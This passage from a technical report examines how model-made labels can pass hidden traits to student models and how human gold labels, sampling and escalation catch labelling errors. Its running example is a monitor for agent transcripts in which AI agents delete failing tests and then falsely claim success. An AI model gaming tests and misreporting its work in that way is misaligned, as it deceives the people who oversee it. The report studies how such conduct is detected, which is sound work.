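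Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with scores. Students with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored their outputs. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring outputs more likely. The researchers compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal, and found a shift towards the first judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments. In two experiments, they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, and the transfer disappeared.

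The shifts were small. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7% between the students, and the animals that students actually named rarely changed. Kim and Choi then gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They found shifts at some point in training in 7 of 12 experiments, and the students' answers changed in 4 of those. Some shifts went against the judge's preference. The judge scored text by its probability, as in the main test by Magistrali and colleagues, so the result may not carry over to a judge that follows written guidelines on a real task.

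### How much a label can carry

A choice from a fixed list of K options carries at most log₂K bits of information, so a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. If 10% of the labels are "yes", each label carries about 0.47 bits on average, or about 4,700 bits for 10,000 labels. A sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 999 can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 sequences can carry about a million.

A label has even less room for a hidden trait than this suggests, because the item and the guidelines should largely determine the answer. If 95% of the transcripts have only one defensible label, two acceptable sets of 10,000 labels can differ on at most 500 of them. A written rationale leaves much more room, because the labeller chooses its wording even when the guidelines settle the label.

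The number of bits is only a rough guide to the risk. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to weaken the transfer, but it grew stronger as they went from three digits to one. Small amounts of information also add up. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* explains that a student can recover the probabilities behind a teacher's answers if it sees enough samples. Soft labels from a model give the student those probabilities directly. On one task in *Beyond Owls*, the effect was significant only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled answers. A soft label made from three proposers' votes reveals much less, since it can take only four values.

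A model can also influence a student by choosing which items to keep. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that selects existing preference data by how well it agrees with a biased teacher. Filtering and enrichment can therefore affect a student even if people supply all the labels.

### When the student labels the next round

A developer may use the trained student to label new data, since it costs little to run and is often more accurate than the original labeller. Scattered mistakes should become rarer, but systematic mistakes can become more entrenched. In the deleted-test example, the original labels were right on 50 of the 250 cases, but the student's labels would be wrong on all 250, so an auditor comparing labels on similar transcripts would no longer find disagreements to investigate.

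This arrangement can also provide the shared starting point that helps hidden traits pass from labeller to student. If each new student starts from the same base model, the labeller and student are closely related in every round.

The inheritance test by Li and colleagues is close to a second round of labelling. A student trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the training data for a new student, and GPT-4o still favoured the new student. With new prompts, the leakage score was 22.3%, almost as high as the 23.6% in the first generation. But both students were trained on written answers, which carry more of a model's style than labels do.

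Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round with labels, although the original judge labelled again. The gap between students trained on normal and reversed labels grew for all three animals when the students imitated the preferred sequences, but shrank for all three when they trained on the preferred and rejected sequences together. A hidden preference therefore doesn't necessarily grow with each round.

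Research on model collapse mostly concerns generated text. When each new model trains on text from the previous one, rare content gradually disappears. Suppose a phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each document. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model that learned only from that sample might never produce it. If every round also includes the original text, the phrase can't vanish from the data.

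Repeated labelling differs from model collapse because new items can keep coming from sources other than the student model. New transcripts would still show agents deleting tests even if every label were wrong, so a person could find and relabel them. The risk is closer to model collapse when the student also writes the items, as in reinforcement learning, or when its labels determine which items are collected.

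### Choosing the labeller and the grader

Using a labeller from a different family than the student should reduce the risk of passing on hidden traits. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another family. They also detected none in 16 tests with larger judges, some of which came from the student's own family. Models that share an origin are riskier to combine. Blank and colleagues found that some traces in one OLMo model's output were meaningful to another model in the family. Whatever its family, a labeller's preference for a certain style can still show in its choices. Mixing labels from several models may dilute any one labeller's preference. Li and colleagues found that, with written answers, leakage rose with the share of training data that came from the judge's own model.

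Leaving out the written rationales removes most of the places where information could be hidden, but it can also remove the most useful part of the training data. A monitor may learn more from an explanation that the agent deleted two tests than from the label "false claim". A developer could train on the labels alone and keep the rationales for reviewers, or have a model from a different family paraphrase the rationales. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, paraphrasing a teacher's data or shuffling its numbers destroyed the hidden signal. But paraphrasing can introduce mistakes and the new model's own style.

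A model's grader should be unrelated to the models that labelled its training data. *CoEval* (2026) drops any judge from the same company as the model under test, but a developer would also have to exclude judges related to the labelling models, which leaves fewer to choose from. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) used a judge from a separate family, which matched the gold labels on only 60–70% of pairs in three small tests. Models from different companies also share many mistakes, so a judge from a separate family can't replace human gold labels.

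Having an unrelated model regrade a sample is a cheap way to check for leakage. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the judge from the same family as the system graded more leniently, but the measured improvement also appeared under an unrelated judge, at 0.129 on 12 tasks compared with 0.069 under the related judge.

Correcting a related grader's bias is harder. In comparisons that humans had labelled, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student more often than it wrongly favoured the student's rival, by 17.8 points. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce the difference, which was then 18.7 points, but adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

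### Testing the student's behaviour

The student still needs testing after the data has been checked. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a set of examples can also depend on the other data in the mix. The tests should therefore use the student trained on the complete data.

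A useful test compares the student with a control trained from the same starting model on the same items, but with labels from another source. Without this control, the developer can't tell whether a preference came from the labels or was already in the starting model. The developer should also record the probabilities of different answers, because Kim and Choi often found shifts in these probabilities that did not appear in the answers.

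Testing for one suspected trait may miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour could also increase the student's preference for similar colours. A test can also miss behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *Beyond Owls* showed that such behaviour can pass through number sequences.

To test the transcript monitor, a developer could take transcripts with known labels and have several models rewrite each agent's closing message without changing its claims. If the monitor flags false claims less often when a model from the labeller's family has rewritten the message, it has probably learned the labeller's leniency towards that family.

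## How can the quality of the labels be measured?

To measure the accuracy of its labels, a developer has to compare a random sample of them with gold labels that people made without seeing the models' answers. A few hundred items are enough to estimate an overall error rate, but estimating how many rare cases the models missed takes more. Agreement among models is much easier to measure, but it can be high even when the labels are wrong.

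### Agreement without accuracy

Cognitive distortions are biased patterns of thought, such as blaming oneself for events outside one's control. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label them in 2,530 messages. They ran each setting five times. Agreement between GPT-4's runs was up to 0.78, measured by a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Two human annotators had given the same label to only 33.7% of the messages they both read.

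In one message, a mother writes that her five-year-old daughter hears voices. When asked for the dominant distortion, GPT-4 answered "personalization" in all five runs, while GPT-4o answered "no distortion" in all five. At least one model must be wrong, even though both were consistent.

Classifiers trained on the models' labels scored higher than those trained on human labels. However, the two kinds of classifier were tested against different labels, and consistent labels are easier to predict whether or not they are correct. Experts who compared the two sets of labels showed no clear preference and agreed little with one another.

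Repeated runs of one model mainly measure how random its answers are. Agreement between different models is better evidence that a label is correct, but on one of the tasks described earlier, even when nine models all agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

### Gold labels made with a model's help

Gold labels made with a model's help can make the pipeline look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 directories of code, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. For most of the directories, the "ground truth" used to check the judge therefore came from another model. The gold labels that Ahtisham and colleagues made with Gemini's help have a similar weakness.

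A model can also influence the gold labels by choosing what people see. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, linked phrases in car adverts to the manufacturer's list of features for each car. Gemini models marked the phrases and shortlisted about 16 features for each. People corrected the marked phrases and then picked features from the shortlists. If a shortlist left out the right feature, the annotator could not pick it, and the gold data would record it as absent from the advert.

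The researchers also replaced 30 records from two unreliable annotators with labels from a Gemini model. A manual review had confirmed that both annotators misread the task. The change was small, but using a model's labels in place of those from the people who disagree most also brings the gold labels closer to that model's.

Ventirozos and colleagues took a sample of 1,445 links made by one model alone and asked two models from other companies to judge them. One rejected 1.5% of the links and the other 2.3%. Neither model looked for links that the first had missed, so the check gives some evidence about precision but none about recall.

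### Designing a gold set

A gold set should start with a random draw from all the items, including those that were easy for the pipeline. If it contained only disputed items, the labels would look worse than they are. People should then label the sample from the raw items and the guidelines, without seeing any model labels. Otherwise the models can look much more accurate than they are, as GPT-4 did in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Ideally, two people label each item separately and a third settles their disagreements.

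The developer also has to use separate gold items for tuning the prompt and for the final measurement. Someone who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the gold items may be choosing a prompt that was lucky on those items. Ventirozos and colleagues developed their prompt on the same 1,301 records they used to compare the model with people, so the model's kappa of 0.68 may be slightly too high.

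### How many gold items are enough?

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

items. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

A random sample of about 300 labels with no errors rules out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of n labels would contain no errors with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299.

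| What the developer wants to show | Gold items needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate near 5%, to within 2 points | 456 |
| Error rate near 5%, to within 1 point | 1,825 |
| Error rate below 1%, with no errors in the sample | 299 |
| Error rate below 1%, with one error in the sample | 473 |

These figures are accurate only if the gold labels are right. If 2% of the gold labels are wrong, even a perfect set of labels will appear to have a 2% error rate.

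A single random sample gives little information about a rare class. In the transcript example, at least one of the two proposers with correlated errors flags 897 of the 1,000 false claims and 710 honest transcripts. Both pass the other 8,393 transcripts, which include 103 false claims. A random sample of 456 from the whole collection would contain about five of those 103. The developer should therefore draw one sample from the flagged transcripts and another from those both proposers passed.

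Suppose people read 300 of the 8,393 transcripts that both proposers passed and find 4 false claims. That suggests the proposers missed about 112 false claims in total, for a recall of 897 / (897 + 112), or 89%. With only 4 found in the sample, recall could plausibly be from 76% to 97%. Even if the sample contained none, the proposers could have missed up to 84, and recall could be as low as about 91%.

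To calculate the overall error rate, the developer has to weight each sample's error rate by the size of the group it came from. About 44% of the flags are wrong, compared with an estimated 1.3% of the joint passes. The weighted error rate is about 8%, whereas a plain average of the two rates would be 23%.

### Correcting an average with a small gold sample

Gold labels can also correct a statistic calculated from the models' labels. The method, called prediction-powered inference, comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023). In its simplest form, the estimate is

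mean of the model labels on all items + mean of (gold label − model label) on the gold sample.

Suppose a single proposer flags 1,250 of the 10,000 transcripts, or 12.5%. People label a random 500 of the 10,000 and find that the proposer wrongly flagged 22 and missed 10. The mean difference is (10 − 22) / 500, or −2.4 percentage points, so the corrected share of false claims is 10.1%, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. With the 500 gold labels alone, the margin would be about 2.6 points, and reducing it to 2.2 would take about 710 gold labels.

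The correction works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the gold sample is random. But it corrects only the average, so the wrong flags stay in the training data and a monitor will learn from them.

Another approach is to work backwards from the proposer's error rates to the true share of transcripts that should be flagged. If the proposer has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and flags 12.5% of the transcripts, the true share is (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates in a more elaborate estimate and lets them differ between parts of the data. That matters if, for example, a proposer has a much lower recall on agents that deleted failing tests.

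### How much gold data a judge can save

The reduction in the number of gold labels needed depends on the correlation ρ between the model's labels and the gold labels. If the developer gives the model's labels the best possible weight in the correction, the number needed is the original number multiplied by 1 − ρ². In the example, ρ² is about 0.46, so the 500 gold labels would be as informative as about 930 used alone.

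Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if a model judges whether another model's answers are right and is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 5% of a pipeline's labels are wrong, and a judge is also wrong about 5% of the labels. At best, the judge rejects every wrong label and makes all its mistakes on right ones. It then rejects 10% of the labels, half of them mistakenly. ρ² is then 0.9 / 1.9, or about 0.47, so the developer still needs about 240 of the 456 gold labels.

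A much more accurate judge could save more, but a developer who had one would probably use it to label the data, unless it cost too much to run on every item.

### Can a model replace a human annotator?

Where there is no answer key, researchers can check whether a model agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed the alternative annotator test for this purpose. As *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the researcher leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining annotators. The model's score is given a small allowance because the model is cheaper, and the model passes if it does at least as well as half of the people.

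The older test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues developed with all three researchers behind the original, removes that requirement:

1. Draw items at random, with repeats allowed, and take three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the model's.
3. Measure agreement among the three labels before and after the replacement, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.
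4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if agreement stays within the allowed margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's agreement may fall by up to 0.04, to 0.56. About 100 items are often enough for a good model to pass.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. With the best of up to five prompts for each combination, 95 passed, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results depended most on the task. Every model passed when rating restaurant reviews, but none passed when rating how persuasive a text was. On one image dataset with known answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as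 the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

A pass means that the model's label is about as useful as one more label from a typical annotator. That may not be enough to replace two annotators and an adjudicator, whose combined label should be better than any one person's.

### Bias shared by people and models

Omar and colleagues also simulated labellers with a shared bias. For each item, they picked one wrong answer in advance, and a biased labeller who made a mistake gave that answer at least half the time. The table shows how often each test passed simulated models that were less or more accurate than the simulated people.

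| Who has the bias | Test | Less accurate models that passed | More accurate models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and model | AltRA-Test | 2% | 100% |
| People and model | Alternative annotator test | 1% | 98% |
| People only | AltRA-Test | 2% | 91% |
| People only | Alternative annotator test | 18% | 90% |

AltRA-Test rarely passed a worse model in either case. When only the people had the bias, both tests failed about a tenth of the better models, because a model that avoids a common human mistake agrees with people less often.

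In these simulations, the labellers share a tempting wrong answer, but whether one of them makes a mistake on an item doesn't depend on whether the others do. This leaves out the most worrying case, which is that a cleverly worded false claim might mislead nearly everyone. A model that was also misled would agree with the people and look like a good annotator. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

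The test is also unreliable when people hardly agree with each other. When human agreement was below 0.05, a simulated model that answered at random passed in 62–92% of runs. It never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, and the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or higher.

### Do models and people disagree about the same items?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that recent models and attentive people label political texts about equally well. They took yes-or-no tasks from 14 published studies, with 100 texts for each. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled the texts using the same written rules.

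On the seven tasks where people agreed more, human agreement averaged 0.61, and the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the oldest model. On the other seven, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the models matched one person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed.

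Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person disagree, the cause is often an ambiguous text or rule rather than a mistake by the model. For one task, they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the human labellers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans. Two small models agreed less, perhaps because the longer rules were harder to follow. A developer who finds low agreement should check the rules before blaming the labellers.

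These results are more favourable to models than those of AltRA-Test, in which models failed more than half of the time. One reason may be that Nakamura and colleagues compared averages over several tasks, which can hide a model's poor performance on one of them. They also gave their human labellers no training or practice round, and they point out that a trained team would probably agree more. Above all, equal agreement doesn't show that either the models or the people are right, because both may misread the same texts in the same way.

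### Measuring a proposer's influence

When people correct a model's drafts, the developer needs to know how much they kept because it was right and how much because nobody questioned it. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem in NormBench, a collection of 2,290 legal and policy provisions. Each label is a tree that shows which exceptions override which rules. A language model drafted the trees, and six annotators with legal training corrected them.

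In an audit of 200 drafts, 80 (40%) had the right structure without edits. The share was 25% for provisions with nested exceptions and 18% for those with overlapping exceptions. So the annotators did more than approve drafts, but the audit doesn't show whether they caught every mistake.

Two further checks tested whether the original drafts had influenced the annotators. In the first, people labelled 100 items from scratch, and the links in their trees matched the released ones with an F1 of 0.97. In the second, a different model drafted 100 items, and the corrected trees were at least 98% similar to the released ones. Both figures should have been lower if the original drafts had strongly influenced the annotators. However, an average over 100 items could hide some influence on the hardest provisions, where most drafts were wrong.

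A developer could run a similar check on the transcripts by randomly choosing which ones annotators see with a draft label. Suppose annotators without drafts catch 45 of 50 false claims, while annotators who see similar claims with the draft label "honest" catch 30 of 50. The drafts would then be causing annotators to miss about a third of the false claims they would otherwise catch.

Labels drafted by models can also favour particular models when the finished labels are used as a test. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark for checking whether a mathematical statement keeps its meaning when translated into the formal language Lean. Annotators linked matching passages in the two versions. For one of the benchmark's sources, tools running GPT and Claude models proposed the passages and a person then refined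 each one. Four of the eight models tested were also GPT or Claude models.

Feng and colleagues looked for favouritism by comparing each model's score on the source with proposed passages to its score on the other sources. The GPT and Claude models scored 70% as high on that source as on the others, and so did the other four models on average. This comparison accounts for some models being better overall. But it would miss a bias that helped all eight models equally, for example if the proposed passages were of a length that language models tend to choose.

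### When there is no single right answer

People sometimes disagree because they have different views, not because one of them has made a mistake. A majority label then hides the minority's view, and a model that ignores that view scores better when tested against the label. Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in a dataset on whether chatbot conversations are safe, in which 123 people had each labelled every item. Four models passed AltRA-Test against the whole pool. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three narrowly failed in the Latinx group, although a model is more likely to fail at least one test when it has to pass 13.

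The gold set can record more than one answer when a question has several defensible ones. Chen and colleagues marked 198 parts of their provisions as ambiguous, mostly because the text didn't settle which of two overlapping rules took priority. They published alternative trees for important cases. Accepting these alternatives raised the share of ambiguous parts whose structure of exceptions was scored as exactly right from 41% to 49%.

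An item can also lack the information needed to decide. To test whether models detect this, Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text and stated assumptions from 85 items, so that either verdict was defensible. GPT-6 Astra identified only 28.2% of them as undecidable. It judged nearly all of them correctly once the missing context was supplied under either reading, so the mathematics was not the difficulty. A labelling form that offers only "yes" and "no" would prevent people from recording such cases too, and the gold set would then reward whichever guess the annotator made.

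The final figures can reflect uncertainty about individual items. Suppose reviewers decide that 300 of the 10,000 transcripts could be read either way, for example because the agent wrote "this should work now", and that 950 of the others contain a false claim. Nakamura and colleagues would report the share of transcripts with a false claim as a range, from 9.5% if none of the 300 counts to 12.5% if all of them do. To avoid reading every transcript, a developer can use disagreement among models to make a first guess at which transcripts are ambiguous, then correct that guess with a random sample that people have checked, just as prediction-powered inference corrects an average.

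## Which items should go to a person or another source?

People should mostly check items that are likely to be wrong, such as those the models disagree on. They should also check a random sample of the items the models confidently agree on, because otherwise nobody will find the mistakes the models share. For some items, running code or looking up a document is more reliable than asking another model.

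### Rules for choosing items

Suppose a developer can afford model labels for all 10,000 transcripts but only 500 human checks. The models are cheap but share many errors. People cost more and also make mistakes, though often different ones. The developer could choose the 500 transcripts in several ways:

- Disagreement: run two or more proposers, accept the labels they agree on, and send the rest to people.
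- Low confidence: ask a model how likely its label is to be right, and send people the items below a threshold.
- Random audit: draw items without looking at the models' answers.
- Expected loss: compare the cost of each check with the harm it is likely to prevent.

For the last rule, let p be the probability that a label is wrong, L the cost of a wrong label, h the probability that a person gets the item wrong, and c the cost of a check. Replacing the label with a person's is worthwhile if

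(p − h)L > c.

If having a person check a label costs $2, a wrong label costs $20 and people are wrong 5% of the time, the check pays off when p, the probability that the model's label is wrong, is above 15%. If p is 1%, the person's label is more likely to be wrong than the model's. The developer can also set a higher cost for missing a false claim than for wrongly flagging a true one. But the developer has to estimate p, and an estimate based on the models' agreement or confidence will be too low for mistakes they all make confidently.

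### Confident mistakes

Low confidence is a less useful sign of error when a classifier's training labels come from a model. In Hakimi and colleagues' study of TikTok comments, classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with a confidence above 0.90, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on a Qwen model's labels. A person who checked only low-confidence items would miss these errors.

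*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), on historical documents, uses disagreement between independent models, rather than one model's confidence, to choose which items people review. Reviewers see two conflicting answers, which should reduce anchoring because neither is the default. Comparing the models' answers catches a confident mistake by one model, but not a mistake that both make.

An existing label from another source can expose some mistakes that the models share. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions, all the usable answers matched one another but differed from the answer key. The key might be wrong, or the models might have made the same mistake, so these questions are good candidates for a human check.

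On some tasks, unanimous labels are quite reliable. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) looked for inconsistent materials in 1,507 tasks in which AI agents must reproduce known software bugs. One model assessed every task twice. Its answers differed on 107 tasks, which went to human experts, who rejected both answers in four cases. A blind review of 90 of the 1,400 tasks where the answers agreed found two wrong labels. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated an error rate of about 0.85%, or 12 labels, though this is rough because it rests on only two errors.

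The product-data audit by Scarinci and colleagues also supports escalating items the models disagree on, since it found no errors in 100 unanimous labels. A second expert relabelled all 400 items in the audit and agreed with the first on 395. With only 100 unanimous labels checked, their error rate could still be up to about 3%.

### Dividing 500 checks

The two correlated proposers from the transcript example disagree on about 714 transcripts. Suppose that the pipeline labels each of these "honest" unless a person checks it, and that the person's label is always correct.

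| Proposers' answers | Transcripts | Wrong labels | Errors corrected per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 714 | 194 | 27 |
| Both flag | 893 | 190 | 21 |
| Both pass | 8,393 | 103 | 1 |

If all 500 checks go to disputed transcripts, people correct about 136 of the 487 wrong labels. If the checks go to a random sample of the whole collection, people correct only about 24. A mixed plan with 350 checks on disputed transcripts, 50 on joint flags and 100 on joint passes would correct about 107.

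The mixed plan corrects 29 fewer labels than the first plan, but it shows the developer that roughly a fifth of the joint flags are wrong, and it may also show why. Suppose that in 100 of the 190 wrong joint flags, the agent fixed its code and reran the tests successfully, but both proposers looked only at the first run. A sample of 50 joint flags would contain about six such cases, enough for the developer to notice the pattern. A clearer prompt might then correct most of the 100.

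The sample of joint passes is less informative, with a 29% chance of containing no errors. The developer can start with these small samples, then decide where to use the remaining checks.

### Escalation in practice

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* considers adding more models instead of people, but reports that a second or third model usually gave the same label as the first. It gives no figure for how often this happened.

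The system has one confidence threshold for accepting a "violation" label and another for accepting "no violation". The developers tried many pairs of thresholds to find the one that let the model label the most videos while keeping overall quality at least as good as that of human labelling. Human labour fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions.

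Staff also audit automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human labels. A threshold that is safe on average may be too lenient for some videos. For sexually suggestive content, for example, the most advanced labeller's F1 ranged from 72.4 to 79.1 across the five largest language groups.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) describes using models to tag 257 papers by the concerns they raise about evaluating language technology. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 each chose tags from a list of 22. They chose identical sets for 217 papers, and the researchers provisionally kept those. The other 40 papers went to GPT-6 Astra, which could pick either set or write a new one. The researchers then checked the tags for all 257 papers against the text, including those the models had agreed on. Checking every item this way is feasible for a few hundred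 papers but not for most training sets.

Escalating every disagreement can still leave people with most of the work. Musacchio, Giner Pulero and colleagues (2026), in *QuanReview*, compared human annotations with GPT-4.1's in 635 humanitarian documents. Each annotation linked a number to its unit, a type of event and any modifier such as "at least". Only 53 documents (8%) had no conflicts and could be merged automatically. In the rest, fixed rules handled 1,513 records:

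- They kept 792 exact matches.
- They kept 434 records that appeared only in the human annotations.
- They set aside 287 records that appeared only in the model's annotations for another round of labelling.

People had to consider the remaining 3,131 conflicts, an average of 5.4 per reviewed document. They combined fields from both versions in 82.7% of the outcomes they settled, so a form that only let them choose one version would have been inadequate.

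Reviewers could also flag a conflict that they couldn't resolve. Individual reviewers flagged between 2.0% and 24.5% of their cases, though the rates may differ partly because they had different documents. When five reviewers judged the same 78 conflicts, they agreed on which to flag no more than expected by chance. One person's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to which items need a second person.

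*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an e-commerce system that divides items among cheap models, a reasoning model and human reviewers, with a limited budget for human review. The paper recommends recalibrating or retraining the router for each new pair of models, because a rule that suits one pair may not suit another.

### Mistakes by the people who check

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked attributes of the speaker, such as being vegetarian, in more than 10,000 texts. An expert later reviewed the items on which people and models had disagreed. On these items, the original human labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes, but recall was often around 0.5. Recall was probably higher across all the texts. Models found some of the cases people had missed, which suggests sending people possible omissions to check as well as suspect labels.

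Experts can also disagree about difficult items. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, two adjudicators judged some sections of medical answers. Chance-corrected agreement was low among both medical experts and fact-checkers, so the paper treats their decisions as further evidence rather than the final truth. For the hardest items, a developer may need to pay more than one person to judge each item or keep several candidate labels.

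### Confidence thresholds with a guarantee

A developer can use gold labels to choose a confidence threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method with a statistical guarantee for judging which of two answers people would prefer. The user sets a tolerated rate of disagreement α, and the method looks for a threshold λ such that

P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

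It works as follows:

1. Collect human labels for a calibration set of about 500 items, and record the model's answer and confidence for each.
2. Set a very high threshold and count how often the model's accepted answers differ from the human labels.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds α.

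Suppose α is 10% and 200 calibration items are above the threshold. With the researchers' settings, the method accepts that threshold only if the model and people disagree on at most 14 of the 200, or 7%. This margin keeps the chance of choosing too low a threshold under 10%.

A good confidence estimate lets the method accept more items. Because the models were overconfident, Jung and colleagues gave each model several sets of examples, each labelled by a different person, and averaged the resulting probabilities. On one dataset, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 21.7 points to 9.5. Using random labels in the examples reduced it to 11.3, so most of the gain seems to come from varying the prompt rather than imitating particular people.

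The full system starts with a small model and passes uncertain items to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, it answered 63.2% of items, leaving 36.8% that would need a person or another source. It met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random trials, compared with 54.4% for GPT-4 with a threshold that merely met the target on the calibration set.

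The guarantee applies to the average over all accepted items, so it can hold even if every label for a rare kind of item is wrong. For example, if the agent deleted a test in 3% of the accepted transcripts and the model mislabelled all of them, the overall error rate could still be below a 10% limit. The guarantee also assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. In one test, the guarantee held for answers from models that were not in the calibration set, but it could still fail on a new kind of agent behaviour.

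### Using a critic to find suspect labels

In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels every item and a critic model estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then review the most suspect labels. The best critic was usually a different model from the labeller, although a model checking its own labels did nearly as well on most datasets. Writing out their reasoning helped critics more consistently than it helped labellers.

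The researchers trained student models on six tasks involving images, text or both, with GPT-4o as both labeller and critic. People reviewed 10% to 34% of the labels, depending on the task. On five tasks, the students came within 2 points of the accuracy of students trained only on human labels, and on the sixth the gap was 3.3 points. Without human review, the gaps ranged from 2.9 to 10.2 points. The researchers set the number of reviews equal to the number of labels GPT-4o had got wrong, which a developer would have to estimate from gold labels.

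They also changed the training loss to account for errors in the labels that nobody reviewed. If π is the probability that an item goes to a person, the loss for a reviewed item is

model-label loss + (human-label loss − model-label loss) / π.

Unreviewed items keep the model-label loss. If an item's probability of review, π, is 0.1, its correction counts ten times, to stand in for similar errors that nobody checked. On average, this gives the same loss as using human labels for every item, as long as every item has some chance of review.

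Very small values of π make training unstable. In a test on car photographs, the students' accuracy was only 11.5% when π was proportional to the critic's estimate, compared with 86.0% when people reviewed every label above a fixed level of suspicion. But labels below that level are never reviewed, so the new loss can't correct errors that the critic confidently misses.

### Repeated checks under a shared bias

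Another check is useful only if its result depends on whether the label is right. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, built a system that takes this into account when choosing the next check. For each item, it estimates two hidden states: whether the current label is correct, and whether a shared bias is influencing the judges. The bias could be a preference for longer answers, for example, and the system assumes that it stays the same throughout the checks on an item. It can then take one of five actions:

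- Accept the current label.
- Inspect it by asking a judge whether it is right.
- Relabel the item, and replace the current label if the new one differs.
- Arbitrate by paying a more reliable source for a final decision.
- Leave the item unresolved.

The probability that a judge supports the current label is σ(w + d) if the label is right and σ(−w + d) if it is wrong. w measures how well the judge can tell right labels from wrong ones, and d is the effect of the bias, which is zero when the bias is inactive. The table uses values from an example in the paper where the bias favours the current label.

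| Current label | Bias | Inspection passes | New label agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Inactive | 73% | 77% |
| Right | Active | 95% | 88% |
| Wrong | Inactive | 27% | 23% |
| Wrong | Active | 73% | 40% |

When the bias is active, an inspection is just as likely to pass a wrong label as it is to pass a right label when the bias is absent. More inspections of the same kind therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

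Suppose a label starts with a 60% chance of being right, and the bias has a 50% chance of being active. Suppose also that the label is actually wrong and the bias is active, so about 15 of 20 inspections pass. A method that doesn't account for the bias multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, for each pass, and divides them by the same number for each failure. With ten more passes than failures, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 33,000, so the method gives the wrong label an almost 100% chance of being right.

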